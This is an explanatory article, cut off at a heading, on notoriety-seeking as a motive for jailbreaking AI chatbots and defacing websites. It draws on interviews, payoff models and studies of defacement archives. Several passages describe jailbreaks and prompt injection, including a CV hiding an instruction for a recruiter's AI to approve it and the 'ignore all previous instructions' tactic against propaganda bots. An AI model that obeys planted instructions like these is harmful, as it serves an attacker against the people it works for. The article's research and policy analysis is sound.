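# Notoriety-seeking as a motive for attacks on and with prominent AI systems

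## What counts as attacking an AI system for notoriety?

Notoriety-seeking means doing something forbidden or shocking to win notice and credit for it, from peers or from the public. Researchers have long listed it among the reasons people break into computers. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, AI products have offered a new and very visible target, and some of the people who attack them, or misuse them in public, plainly enjoy the attention. It is harder to say how many do, or how much the attention matters to them. These questions matter for policy because publicity denial (deliberately withholding the attention, name or credit that an attacker wants) can only work on somebody who wants those things, so it does nothing against a thief. Even against attackers who want attention, it may only cause displacement, where the blocked act moves to another place, target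 or method.

### Models, safeguards and ways past them

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is most likely to come next and adding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they don't. A company then builds the model into a product that people can use, as with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A prominent AI system is a model or product, such as ChatGPT, that is so well known that an attack on it is news in itself.

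Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Post-training makes the model refuse some requests, filters scan what the user types and what the model writes, and monitoring looks for suspicious use. Companies combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. According to developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, prompt injection, a common kind of attack, succeeded less often over time, but still fairly often if the attacker got ten tries. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers at the research group FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on leading models, asking for help with hacking and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some systems held up, but others had numerous weaknesses.

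A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as an attack by the system's own user, who receives the forbidden output. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions while working for someone else. The attacker may never use the system directly. (NIST also classes some attacks by the user as prompt injection, but the narrower sense is more useful for sorting out motives.) In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. This can work because a model treats everything it reads as text to continue, with no built-in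 boundary between material to process and instructions to follow.

An ordinary intrusion needs none of this. Somebody steals a password or exploits a bug and gets into a company's servers, as they might at a bank, and AI may be merely what the company happens to sell. The prize could be customer records, or it could be the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. (As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights, though intruders had got into Microsoft's email systems.)

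Some of these attacks are better than others for attracting an audience. A jailbreak requires no programming and produces a screenshot that most people can understand. A server intrusion stays invisible until somebody announces it.

### Whose notice the attacker wants

Peers are the smallest audience and perhaps the most attentive. Peer reputation, meaning standing among other hackers or jailbreakers, needs no press coverage. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave in the winter of 2022–23. One of them put the core of the scene at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". A group that small can give credit for a trick that no newspaper would explain. Website defacement (breaking into a site and replacing its content) even has its own archives, which check and credit attackers' reports.

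Public attention is notice from the press, social media or officials outside the attacker's own circle. Another interviewee had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the Canterbury Tales, and about 100,000 people saw the result. That request wasn't forbidden, but the pleasure of a viral joke is probably a fair part of the appeal of a viral jailbreak too. Demonstrative misuse, which is harmful or forbidden use of AI meant to show others that it is possible, also seeks public attention.

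Employers and customers can also turn credit into pay. One interviewee said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this," and called the answer banal. Many of the 28 interviewees mentioned social credit, but largely when asked about outside rewards. Their main reasons were curiosity, fun and worry about the harm these models might do. Inie and colleagues sought out the people who posted most in open forums, so their sample was unlikely to include anyone who kept jailbreaks quiet.

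*Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), by Edwards, Williams and colleagues, reviewed research on hackers and other cybercriminals, focusing on studies from 2012 onward. It found support for a desire for status and recognition as a motive, alongside money, revenge, curiosity, excitement and ideology.

One test for notoriety-seeking is whether the attacker would still act if nobody could ever find out. Someone acting out of curiosity would. One of the jailbreakers described falling into a trance of trial and error for an hour or two over something he hadn't meant to try. A thief would prefer to go undetected. A sacked employee who wants revenge needs the old boss to suffer, and possibly to know why, but doesn't need a wider audience. Hacktivists, who hack to make a political point, do need an audience, and so do some safety researchers, who may think that only a public failure will get a company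 to act.

For those cases it helps to ask whether the attacker would be just as satisfied if somebody else got the credit. An activist who cares about the message could accept that. One interviewee fits this pattern. He wanted people to see that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have his models under control, and he wrote up a collection of jailbreaks for general readers. He then made a point of telling the interviewers that most of the examples were other people's work.

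These questions rarely have clear answers, because one act often has several motives. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives each type of attacker a leading motive, such as ideology for hacktivists and curiosity or entertainment for thrill seekers, which is reasonable for planning defences. Interviews show a more mixed picture. *Malicious User Experience Design Research for Cybersecurity* (2018) summarises a study in which Orly Turgeman-Goldschmidt interviewed 54 Israeli hackers, who talked about fun, curiosity, power, economic justice and revenge. Motives also overlap in a well-known typology of hackers by Rogers, which Edwards and colleagues describe. His "cyber-punks" want attention or money, and his political activists are ideologues who seek notoriety.

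### Reading the signs

Asking attackers about their motives produces poor data, because people who hack for recognition have good reason to exaggerate. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 729 self-described hackers, many of them at a contest that people entered for esteem, in which about a quarter said they had broken into the sites of secret agencies. In a later survey of people who used services that knock websites offline, the most common answer to a question about skill, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 10, followed by 1.

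That leaves conduct as evidence of motive. In December 2025, the US agencies FBI, CISA and NSA, with more than 20 partners, issued a warning titled *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*. The targets were industrial control systems at places like water plants, not AI systems, but the agencies judged from the groups' conduct that they were "primarily seeking notoriety" and explained why. Five signs recur in such judgements, and each could have an innocent explanation, or at least a different one.

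A signature or claim of responsibility is the most obvious sign of notoriety-seeking, but researchers routinely sign their work, and extortionists have to claim an attack to collect payment. States also pose as hacktivists. Government agencies assess that a body set up on the Kremlin's behalf created the hacktivist group NoName057(16), so the group's boasts may have served its sponsors at least as much as anyone's ego. A missing signature is also weak evidence, since an attacker can earn a reputation among peers under a pseudonym in a closed chat group.

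A famous target looks like a bid for headlines. It is also where the users, the money and the data are, and a safety researcher has the best reason to test whatever millions of people rely on. Nor do notoriety-seekers always need fame in the victim. The pro-Russian groups went for whoever had left a device exposed, two American dairy farms among them, and supplied the drama themselves with videos. (How far fame draws attacks to AI products in particular depends on the record of real incidents.)

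An attack soon after a product launch can suggest notoriety-seeking, because the press is watching. Inie and colleagues noted that public exposés appeared within hours of each big company's release of a new model. But ordinary curiosity would also lead people to attack a model when it is new. Companies keep changing their models to block known tricks, which gives hobbyists and paid testers a reason to start over at each release. And a warning is most useful before customers build on the product.

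The agencies rely most on exaggeration as a sign of notoriety-seeking. They say the groups present minor incursions as significant breaches to get attention from their peers and the media. Some of this may be ignorance, since the same agencies say the groups often misunderstand the processes they tamper with, and frequently name the wrong victim because they look up a device's owner only after getting into it. It may also be propaganda. Waldman, a news writer at TechTarget, quoted an analyst who, commenting on an earlier warning, considered the inflated claims a deliberate effort to undermine faith in the security of infrastructure. An inflated claim would read much the same whether it was meant as propaganda or as bragging.

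The last sign is the lack of any other gain. If the attacker took no money, stole nothing and had no grudge, recognition becomes one of the most likely motives, along with curiosity and fun. But the gain may be hidden. An intruder can copy data and sell it months later, and the agencies think members of one group, Sector16, may have had indirect support from the Russian government in exchange for particular operations.

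None of these is strong evidence of notoriety-seeking on its own. The evidence is stronger when an attacker sacrifices something for credit, such as by signing an intrusion that could lead to arrest or publishing a jailbreak that would have kept working if kept secret. Even then, an idealist might make the same sacrifice.

### Three invented cases

Someone might post a jailbreak under a known handle an hour after an AI system launches. A thief might find a jailbreak, use it to write scam emails and tell no one. A security firm might break into a famous AI product and publish a report to win customers.

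| Sign | The poster | The thief | The security firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes, a handle | No | Yes, a company name |
| Famous target | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Near a launch | Yes | Only by chance | If the marketing staff pick the date |
| Exaggeration | Depends on the post | No, silence | A standing temptation |
| Little other gain | Apparently | No, money | Apparently, until new clients call |

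The poster shows most of the signs, and is probably after some peer reputation. But someone who found something funny while playing with a new model late at night and shared it would show the same signs. The judgement would shift depending on whether the poster had told the company, whether the post credited the people whose ideas it used, and whether the poster would keep up the hobby if nobody replied for a month.

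The thief is clearly not seeking notoriety, because publicity would lead the company to fix the security hole. Withholding publicity would, if anything, help the thief. The only complication is that a thief may brag to a few friends, which is notoriety-seeking on a very small scale.

The firm shows nearly all the signs of notoriety-seeking, but it wants attention as a way to make money. The definition covers anyone who acts to win notice and credit, and leaves open whether notice has to be the final goal. The firm would not have bothered without an audience, and the work would be worthless to it with a rival's name on the report, so it may depend on credit more than the poster does. Whether the break-in was "forbidden" is harder to settle. If the product's maker had given permission, it was red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that also served as advertising. If the firm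 had no invitation but followed coordinated disclosure, reporting the weakness privately and publishing only after the maker had had time to respond, few people would find it shocking. If it broke in uninvited and published the same afternoon, the label fits. For predicting the effects of less publicity, though, the firm belongs with the notoriety-seekers in all three cases, because it works for press coverage and might leave some weaknesses unfound if there were less of it.

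"Notoriety" is a judgement about motive, not an insult. People who want attention can still do something worthwhile, and much public jailbreaking is lawful or useful. Several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to learn about attacks before building products that those attacks would break. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) go further in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, describing the public jailbreaking of suspected propaganda bots as a nonviolent form of peace building. Their main example is a widely shared screenshot, which they mark as unverified, of somebody asking an account that had been posting Russian propaganda for a cupcake recipe and getting one. Whoever posted it may have done so just for laughs, but if the screenshot is real, it also exposed a bot.

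## How does attention reward an attacker?

*The Economics of Computer Hacking* (Leeson and Coyne, 2005) divides hackers into "good" ones, who break in and then tell the owner about the weakness, greedy ones, who work for whoever pays best, and fame-driven ones, who want the admiration of other hackers. It treats the greedy and the fame-driven as separate markets because a law that discourages one group might in theory encourage the other.

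### Paying in money and paying in fame

Greedy hackers sell their services to criminals in an ordinary market. The threat of prison raises the price they demand, so criminals buy less hacking, though the hackers who stay in the business earn more. Leeson and Coyne concluded that US law was working as intended in this market. They added that governments could subsidise honest security firms so that more skilled hackers would work for them instead of for criminals.

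Hackers who seek fame are rewarded by an audience rather than by customers. They hack more when it brings more fame, and the audience gives more fame when there is more hacking. A penalty could therefore reduce hacking or increase it. It reduces hacking if each extra hack raises the fame that hackers demand by more than it raises the fame the audience gives. If the fame the audience gives grows faster, the two balance again only at a higher level of hacking, so in theory a harsher law produces more of it.

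Leeson and Coyne thought the first case more likely because, they argued, hacking gets costlier the more of it people do, whereas "providing fame is essentially costless". The second point seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if fame is free to provide, it should grow quickly as hacking grows, which is the case where the penalty backfires.

Their conclusion probably still holds, but for a different reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers want 70 units of fame for 30 hacks and one more unit for each further hack, while the audience gives 70 units for 30 hacks and two more for each further one. Now a new law makes hackers want 10 more units at every level. The fame they want would equal the fame they get at 40 hacks and 90 units, which is the perverse result that the law increases hacking. But hackers who start from 30 hacks now want 80 units and get 70, so they cut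 back. Each hack they cut lowers the fame they get by two units and the fame they want by only one, so hacking keeps falling and never moves toward 40.

Leeson and Coyne also considered laws that would ban hacker magazines and restrict bulletin boards and email lists, so that hackers would find it harder to make one another famous. This is an early proposal to deny hackers publicity, among their peers rather than in the press. They expected it to work to some extent, but also expected people to oppose it, with good reason, as a violation of civil liberties.

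Leeson and Coyne had thin evidence that fame matters. They relied heavily on a survey of more than 200 people at two American hacker conventions in 2000, but nobody in it gave reputation as a motive. They set that result aside because security experts, and hackers themselves in other studies, ranked fame high, and because hackers are notorious for misleading researchers. Hackers' habit of misleading researchers is a fair reason to distrust the survey, but it applies to the other studies of hackers too. The mix of hackers has also changed. According to *The Professionalization of the Hacker Industry* (2022), most hackers in the early 2000s were amateurs who wanted fame, a cause or something interesting to do, but crime for money has since overwhelmed those motives. The hobbyists who jailbreak chatbots look more like those amateurs.

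### What other hackers admire

*Hacks, Cracks, and Crime* (Holt, 2005), a sociological study, draws on posts from six hacker forums, interviews with hackers, and Holt's observations at DefCon, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Forum users thanked and complimented people who wrote good tutorials and mocked those who wrote bad ones. One reader accused the writer of a bad tutorial of posting "to earn himself respect, rather than to educate someone else". Seeking credit too openly could therefore hurt a hacker's reputation. Hackers also scornfully called people who attacked with ready-made tools "script kiddies".

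At DefCon, winners of some contests received a black badge that gave them free admission for life. Holt watched people at a party crowd around one of these winners and bring him drinks while he told his story. Most of the hackers he interviewed didn't describe a social benefit from sharing what they knew, but one man had moved "up the social ladder" by fixing other people's bulletin boards. None of Holt's sources reported hacking for money. Most of his interviewees weren't committing serious crimes, though, so their accounts don't show that criminals don't care about money.

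On this account, peers mostly reward skill, while the wider public can't judge skill and responds to damage or a good story. Leeson and Coyne give the example of "Mafiaboy", a 15-year-old who became notorious for knocking some of the largest shopping sites offline in February 2000, which took little skill because he used other people's programs. Similarly, a jailbreak that impresses reporters can bore other jailbreakers.

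### When an attack is worth making

These ideas fit into one line. An attack is worth making when

q × A × c + I + M > K + p × S

Here q is the chance that people notice the attack and believe it, A is the attention available, and c is the share of that attention credited to the attacker. I is the enjoyment and M the money. The terms that count against attacking are K, the effort, p, the chance of punishment, and S, how bad the punishment would be for the attacker. *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (2021) uses a similar formula, with separate terms for the value of what an attacker gets, the satisfaction of winning, prestige among other hackers, and cost. Other formal work leaves out attackers who break the law for fame. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), reputation is a reward for hackers who report weaknesses, and illegal hackers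 seek profit.

Publicity denial can lower any of the first three terms. A newspaper lowers A by ignoring an attack, or c by reporting it without the attacker's name. A company lowers q by giving people reason to doubt the attack. In *Dealing with Terrorism*, the economist Bruno Frey proposes that governments name several groups as possibly responsible for an attack, which would also lower c.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this might achieve. Attention starts at 100 and halves with each repeat because the public tires of the same trick. Everyone notices and believes the attack, and the attacker gets all the credit, so q and c are both 1. Each attack takes 20 units of effort. Money and punishment are zero, and enjoyment starts at zero. The table gives the reward for each attack, which has to exceed 20 to be worth the effort.

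| Attack | No enjoyment, full credit | No enjoyment, half credit | Enjoyment of 15, full credit | Enjoyment of 15, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 50 | 115 | 65 |
| 2nd | 50 | 25 | 65 | 40 |
| 3rd | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 27.5 |
| 4th | 12.5 | 6.25 | 27.5 | 21.25 |
| 5th | 6.25 | 3.1 | 21.25 | 18.1 |
| 6th | 3.1 | 1.6 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Worth making | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Halving the credit removes one attack in both cases, which is a third of the total for the attacker who doesn't enjoy attacking and a fifth for the one who does. To stop the attacks altogether, credit must fall to a fifth of its original level for the first attacker and a twentieth for the second. If the enjoyment were worth more than 20, the second attacker would continue even with no credit.

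In this example, an expected penalty of 10 (say, a one in ten chance of losing 100) raises the bar from 20 to 30. The joyless attacker drops from three attacks to two, and the cheerful one from five to three. For an attacker who enjoys the attacks, a modest penalty is therefore a stronger deterrent than halving the credit. But punishment can also create publicity. Kevin Mitnick, one of the best-known hackers of the 1990s, told his story on television after several arrests, and supporters later broke into the *New York Times* website to protest his prosecution.

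### Predictions

If attention rewards attackers, those who want it should prefer famous targets, because attacking them brings more attention. Famous products also tend to have better defences, so attacking them takes more effort, and fame will attract attacks only if the attention increases faster than the effort. A jailbreak of an obscure chatbot would bring little attention, so it would be worth posting only if it took almost no effort.

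Attention should also reward being first. In the example, whoever comes second gets half the attention. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models programmes in which companies pay for bug reports, and in its model only the first finder is paid. Suppose a jailbreaker can either post at once or report privately and wait for a fix (coordinated disclosure), and there is an even chance that a rival will post first during the wait. Posting now is worth 100. Waiting is worth 75 on average, because the jailbreaker gets 100 if no rival posts first and 50 if one does. Coordinated disclosure would therefore reduce the expected reward by a quarter, and so would spending a week checking that the jailbreak works.

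False claims should be common, and they should outlast real attacks. If inventing an attack takes 1 unit of effort and has a 30% chance of fooling people, a real attack is still much more worthwhile while attention is at 100. By the fourth round, with attention at 12.5, a real attack brings less than the effort it takes, while a false claim still returns 3.75 for an effort of 1. Terrorism offers a loose parallel. Researchers at American University (2014) listed claiming other people's attacks among the lies that terrorist groups tell. But they also reported that only 12.4% of terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2011 drew any claim at all, so many violent groups evidently get something other than credit from an attack.

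Public interest in any one trick will probably fade, leading attackers to stop or try something new. A new AI model, a new kind of target or more shocking output would revive attention. A fall in one sort of attack therefore isn't enough to show that denying attackers publicity worked, because the public may have got bored or the attackers may have moved to a fresher target.

For an attacker who works purely for money, A and c drop out of the formula, so denying publicity should affect them only if the money depends on attention. An extortionist can demand more from a victim who fears headlines, and a security firm looking for customers needs coverage. Denying publicity would affect both through M.

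### Why chatbots are cheap to attack

Jailbreaking a chatbot usually takes less effort than breaking into a company's servers. The attacker needs an account and some patience, and can often start from a prompt that somebody else has posted. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes early chatbots as "trivial to jailbreak". If effort in the example falls from 20 to 1, seven attacks are worth making instead of three, even if the attacker doesn't enjoy them. Halving the credit then removes only one of the seven. To stop them all, the press and the attacker's peers would together have to withhold 99% of the attention.

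Better safeguards have made jailbreaking harder, though more so for some systems than others. CNAS distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, from narrow ones, which work on one or a few. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on one of its defences and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Three months later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Amateurs would probably need much longer than these professionals. But difficulty also makes a jailbreak more impressive to the kind of people Holt studied, so stronger safeguards should discourage casual posters and may attract a few experts.

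The legal risk is usually low, at least in the United States, but the law is unsettled. The main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that deliberately getting past a model's restrictions can qualify, much as tricking a database into revealing restricted records does. He concedes that courts might see a model's refusals as a minor obstacle and not a real barrier, and that it is unclear how to value the model's output, which can determine whether the offence is a felony.

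The Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research or the mere breach of a website's terms, as Robertson reported in *Justice Department pledges not to charge security researchers with hacking crimes*. Someone who posts a jailbreak for laughs may not count as a good-faith researcher. Even researchers who clearly act in good faith have been uneasy. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar report in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that 23 AI experts called in 2024 for legal protection for people who test AI systems, citing uncertainty over how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to products like ChatGPT. Running a scam is a crime whether or not a jailbroken model helped write it.

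### Can anyone check this?

The main objection to the formula is that motives are mixed and nobody can measure them separately. I and c can't be measured directly, and attackers themselves may not know how much the attention mattered. If the values can be chosen freely, the formula can explain any behavior. When a jailbreaker carries on after the audience has left, for example, a defender of the formula can say that the enjoyment must have been higher. Asking attackers doesn't settle the question either, as the gap between Holt's forums and his interviews suggests.

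The terms may also depend on each other. An attack may be less fun with nobody to tell about it, so losing the audience may also remove part of what the example counts as enjoyment. In that case, denying publicity would reduce the attacker's reward by more than the table suggests.

The formula can be useful even if no one measures its terms, because it predicts what happens when one of them changes. If a site that used to credit attackers closes, and safeguards and the law stay the same, attacks by people who wanted credit should fall, but thefts should not. This only requires attackers to do somewhat less of whatever no longer rewards them, without calculating anything.

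Attacks on famous products, or soon after a launch, are weak evidence of notoriety-seeking, because thieves and curious people have their own reasons for both. Publicly posting an attack at once, when a private report would have earned a bounty, is better evidence because the attacker gives up money for credit, although distrust of the company could also explain it. False claims are probably the best evidence, because someone who makes up an attack has solved no puzzle, stolen nothing, and has little to gain except being believed.

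## What do website defacement and hacktivism show about fame as a motive?

Defacers are among the easiest hackers to study because they sign their work and report it themselves. Volunteers have run public archives of these reports since the 1990s, and entries usually include a name, a date and a copy of the altered page. If attention rewards attackers as the payoff model suggests, the archives should show defacers targeting famous sites, acting while a subject is fresh, losing interest as the novelty fades, sometimes claiming false successes, and defacing less when an archive closes.

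### How an archive works

Zone-H, the largest defacement archive, has been running since March 2002. *An Assessment of Web Defacements against Government and Military Domains*, by Holt, Chermak and Freilich, describes how it works. After altering a page, the attacker fills in an online form with a nickname, the site's address, the time, the method and the reason. The archive saves a copy of the altered page, and staff check the report before making it public. If the claim holds up, Zone-H keeps the copy permanently under the attacker's nickname, so the credit outlasts the defacement. The public can see only the latest 600 accepted reports, so a defacer who wants to stay in view has to keep defacing.

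Zone-H also marks some reports as "special". These are often defacements of government, educational and high-profile company sites, according to *An Evidence-Based Investigation on The Offending Behaviors of Website Defacers* (Hoffman, 2024), a dissertation that reviews 30 studies.

Archive staff can check that somebody defaced a site, but not who did it, because anyone can type any nickname into the reporting form. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2024) still considered the nicknames reliable enough to use in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, a study led from the University of Cambridge. A defacer who wants a reputation has good reason to stick to one name. The study collected every report that Zone-H and four smaller archives received in the first half of 2022, 357,848 in total. About 11% were duplicates, partly because defacers report the same hack to several archives so that more people will see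 it.

An archive probably provides most of a defacer's audience, because many defaced sites are so obscure or neglected that hardly anybody notices the change. In one early study that Hoffman reviews, 43% of defacements were still in place after a week and 37% after two weeks, which may mean that few visitors were complaining.

Some defacers also want people to get in touch. *A Deep Dive into Defacement*, by Balduzzi, Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, analysed about 13 million reports from 1998 to 2016. These covered 104,135 defacers, with an average of roughly 125 reports each. A quarter of the pages displayed an email address and 8% a Twitter account, but only 3% a telephone number, which would be easier to trace. A contact address can attract admirers, but also recruits for a cause or customers for a hacking service.

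### What defacers say they want

Holt and colleagues obtained records of all 2,285,256 defacements that attackers reported to Zone-H from 2012 to 2016, and picked out those of US government and military sites (addresses ending in .gov and .mil). Zone-H's form lets attackers choose only one of seven answers about their motive.

| Answer on the form | .gov sites | .mil sites |
|---|---|---|
| Just for fun | 36.4% | 50.9% |
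| Not given | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| To be the best defacer | 16.5% | 11.4% |
| Political reasons | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Revenge | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| As a challenge | 4.3% | about 5% |
| Patriotism | 3.9% | 2.7% |

There were 949 .mil reports. The paper gives a total of 9,712 .gov reports, but the answers add up to 9,212, and the percentages are based on the smaller number.

Politics, revenge and patriotism together account for less than a fifth of either group, so most of these attackers did not claim a cause, even though they had hacked the US government. It is much harder to tell how many wanted fame, because the list of answers did not include it. The closest option, "to be the best defacer", could reflect either private ambition or a wish for applause, and a defacer who enjoys being admired could honestly choose "just for fun".

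The answers themselves are also unreliable, and this is the main criticism in Hoffman's review. Banerjee and colleagues compared the motive that defacers gave Zone-H with the motive they expressed on the defaced page, and the two differed in nearly 52% of cases. Another study found similar inconsistencies, and Zone-H's administrators have confirmed the problem. Hoffman's abstract says that over half of the studies in the field use this data source. (The dissertation's own table lists 14 of 30, which is slightly under half.)

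The mismatch could arise because staff check that the site was hacked, but nobody checks the defacer's stated reason. Someone who has just put the same political slogan on 300 pages may pick whichever answer is quickest. An honest defacer who was angry about a war, enjoyed the hack and hoped to impress friends can choose only one of those reasons. Any study that uses these answers to compare "political" with "recreational" defacers has probably put many people in the wrong group. The .gov and .mil figures have the same weakness.

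The mismatch does not show which of the two motives is real. A defacer writes the page for an audience, and may add a slogan because slogans get noticed. Still, the page gives researchers more evidence than a menu does. Vu and colleagues read the messages on 5,899 Russian and Ukrainian sites defaced in the first half of 2022. They classed 46% as "self-aggrandisement", meaning a signature such as "Hacked by Hero" or greetings to peers, with no other clear motive. Another 21% expressed a motto or a mood, and 22% were empty or random. Fewer than 7% supported either side in the war, and 1.5% had a financial motive.

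The 46% figure is probably the best estimate in this literature of how often fame is the motive, but it has two weaknesses. Three of the five archives use software that accepts a page only if it contains words linked to hacking, such as "Hacked by Me", so signed pages are more likely to be included. The percentages also count pages rather than people, and one defacer claimed 764 Russian pages in a single day by getting into a server that hosted 760 sites.

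More fundamentally, the archives contain only defacements that someone reported. They leave out people who deface a site and tell no one, as well as nearly all hackers who break in to steal. The archives can show how people who want credit behave, but not how common such people are among hackers.

### Who keeps going

Several studies in Hoffman's review track defacers over time instead of asking them about their motives. Van de Weijer and colleagues found six patterns in how often defacers attacked over their careers, from sporadic to chronic. A small minority did most of the defacing, but none of the researchers' data on the defacers predicted who would be in it. Burruss and colleagues found only two groups, with 31% of defacers in the busier one. Defacers who used Twitter were more likely to be in that group, as were those who left political messages. Maimon and colleagues also found that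 defacers who used Twitter and Facebook attacked more often than those who didn't.

Encouragement from an audience could explain this, but the causation could also run the other way, since a prolific defacer has more to post about.

A later experiment by Maimon and colleagues gives better evidence about cause. They spread gossip about police activity among defacers on Facebook. When they sent it to defacers' private inboxes, fewer reoffended over the following week and month, and the attacks were less frequent and less severe. Posting the same gossip on defacers' profiles, where friends could see it, had no such effect. Perhaps defacers didn't want to look frightened in front of friends. If so, an audience both rewards attacks and makes it embarrassing to stop.

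### Famous sites or many sites

The prediction that attackers prefer famous targets is poorly supported. Fredrik Ostergren, a spokesman for the archive Alldas, did tell IT World Canada that well-known sites were the most popular targets, citing the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and Amnesty International. But the .gov and .mil sites that Holt and colleagues studied made up less than half a percent of the five years' reports, though that share is hard to interpret because there are few such sites to attack. Better evidence is that 48% of the .gov defacements and 60% of the .mil ones were mass defacements, in which the attacker alters as many pages on a server as possible at once, so some government sites may have been defaced only because of the server they were on.

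Most defacers seem to go for quantity. Their software scans a whole country's web addresses for weak sites, so the hundredth site takes hardly more effort than the first. Defacing hundreds of obscure sites in an afternoon may bring them more credit than spending weeks on a famous one. In July 2003 an unidentified group organised a contest whose announced goal was to deface as many sites as possible in six hours, with no requirement that they be well known. The Internet Storm Center's *Defacement Contest* (2003) reported that some security companies had seen fewer defacements that week and thought hackers were saving up sites for the day.

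People with a cause are more likely to choose a target for its meaning. In studies Hoffman reviews, Howell and colleagues found that recreational defacers attacked whatever was vulnerable and attacked less where a country had strong defences, while political defacers were not deterred by those defences. Holt and colleagues found that ideological defacers chose sites that would draw attention to their cause. Campaigners may therefore care more about public attention, while hobbyists can be satisfied with peer reputation. However, the unreliable menu may have skewed both comparisons.

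Repeat attacks fit the idea that only novelty earns credit. Holt and colleagues found that 44% of the .gov defacements hit a site that had been defaced before. Their paper describes this as one attacker returning, but Moneva and colleagues, also in Hoffman's review, found that a defacer went back to the same site in only 0.3% of cases. Most repeats therefore probably come from attackers new to the site. Volunteers at Attrition.org, an earlier archive, suspected that people were using its list to find vulnerable sites. In their *General Information and Disclaimer*, they called the practice pathetic and said they would no longer list repeats.

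### Two wars

The day before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian sites accounted for 0.6% of the defacements that Vu and colleagues collected. On the day of the invasion they accounted for 14.5%, or 209 defacements, and a single defacer made 178 of those about seven hours after the invasion began. Attacks on Ukrainian sites peaked two days later at 69. Attacks on both countries' sites returned to normal within a few weeks, and the daily numbers from April to June did not differ significantly from those before the war, although the war continued.

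Some of the increase came from people who were already defacing sites elsewhere and switched targets. Worldwide defacements fell that day, from around 1,400 to 1,000. The war also drew in a few new defacers. The second most active defacer of Russian sites first appeared in mid-February, peaked on the day of the invasion, stayed active for three days and then declined quickly.

Few of these defacers seem to have cared much about the war. Two days after the invasion, the Ukrainian government called for volunteers to join the IT Army of Ukraine, which posted lists of Russian targets on the messaging app Telegram. Of the 3,845 targets listed, only 59 were also defaced, and none on the day that the IT Army posted them. Vu and colleagues also recorded DDoS attacks, which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic and leave no signature. These matched 31% of the IP addresses on the lists,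 and some happened on the day of the posting. They started about a week later than the defacements and lasted longer. The DDoS attackers, who could not sign their work, followed the cause more closely than the defacers, who could. The comparison is rough, though, because some matches can occur by chance and some DDoS attackers may have had other motives.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2025) repeated the analysis for the Israel–Gaza conflict in *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*. There were almost no defacements of Israeli sites in the weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They began a few hours after it and peaked at nearly 140 on 19 October. After three weeks only about five defacers were still active. In the four months after the attack, the archives received 1,791 reports of defaced Israeli sites and 25 of Palestinian ones, although there are far fewer Palestinian sites to attack.

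The cause mattered more this time. Of 1,816 defaced pages, 31% supported the Palestinians and only 12% were purely self-promotion. But the attacks faded as fast as before, so commitment to a cause did not keep the defacers going. Ten defacers made 56% of the attacks, and most of their victims were ordinary Israeli businesses.

Defacements may have declined so quickly because defacers ran out of easy targets or because they got bored. Activity on Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, suggests boredom, because discussion there also faded quickly and nobody needs a vulnerable website to post a comment. Posts mentioning Russia or Ukraine jumped from almost none to more than 120 a day after the invasion and fell back within weeks. Posts about Israel and Gaza reached around 270 a day, dropped to about ten after a week and were almost gone after two weeks. The IT Army's followers also lost interest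 while its organisers were still working. Its lists of targets grew in May and June 2022, but its instructions for volunteers drew about a quarter of the response in those months that they had drawn in March.

This is good evidence for the prediction that interest fades, and weaker evidence that fame drives defacement. Neither study measured press coverage, so neither can show whether defacers were responding to the news or to each other. Boredom with the hack itself would produce the same curve as losing an audience. A newspaper that stopped reporting defacements in mid-March 2022 could have mistaken a decline that was already under way for a result of its decision.

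A campaign can last longer if it has an annual date. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the first defacement under the slogan #OpIsrael, in August 2012, attracted no followers. Members of the Anonymous collective then organised a mass attack for 7 April 2013, Holocaust Remembrance Day. It recurred every April through 2016, and in all 326 defacers made more than 11,000 defacements. An anniversary gives defacers a new chance for attention each year, and organisers who supply ready-made pages make it easier to take part.

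### Claims made for effect

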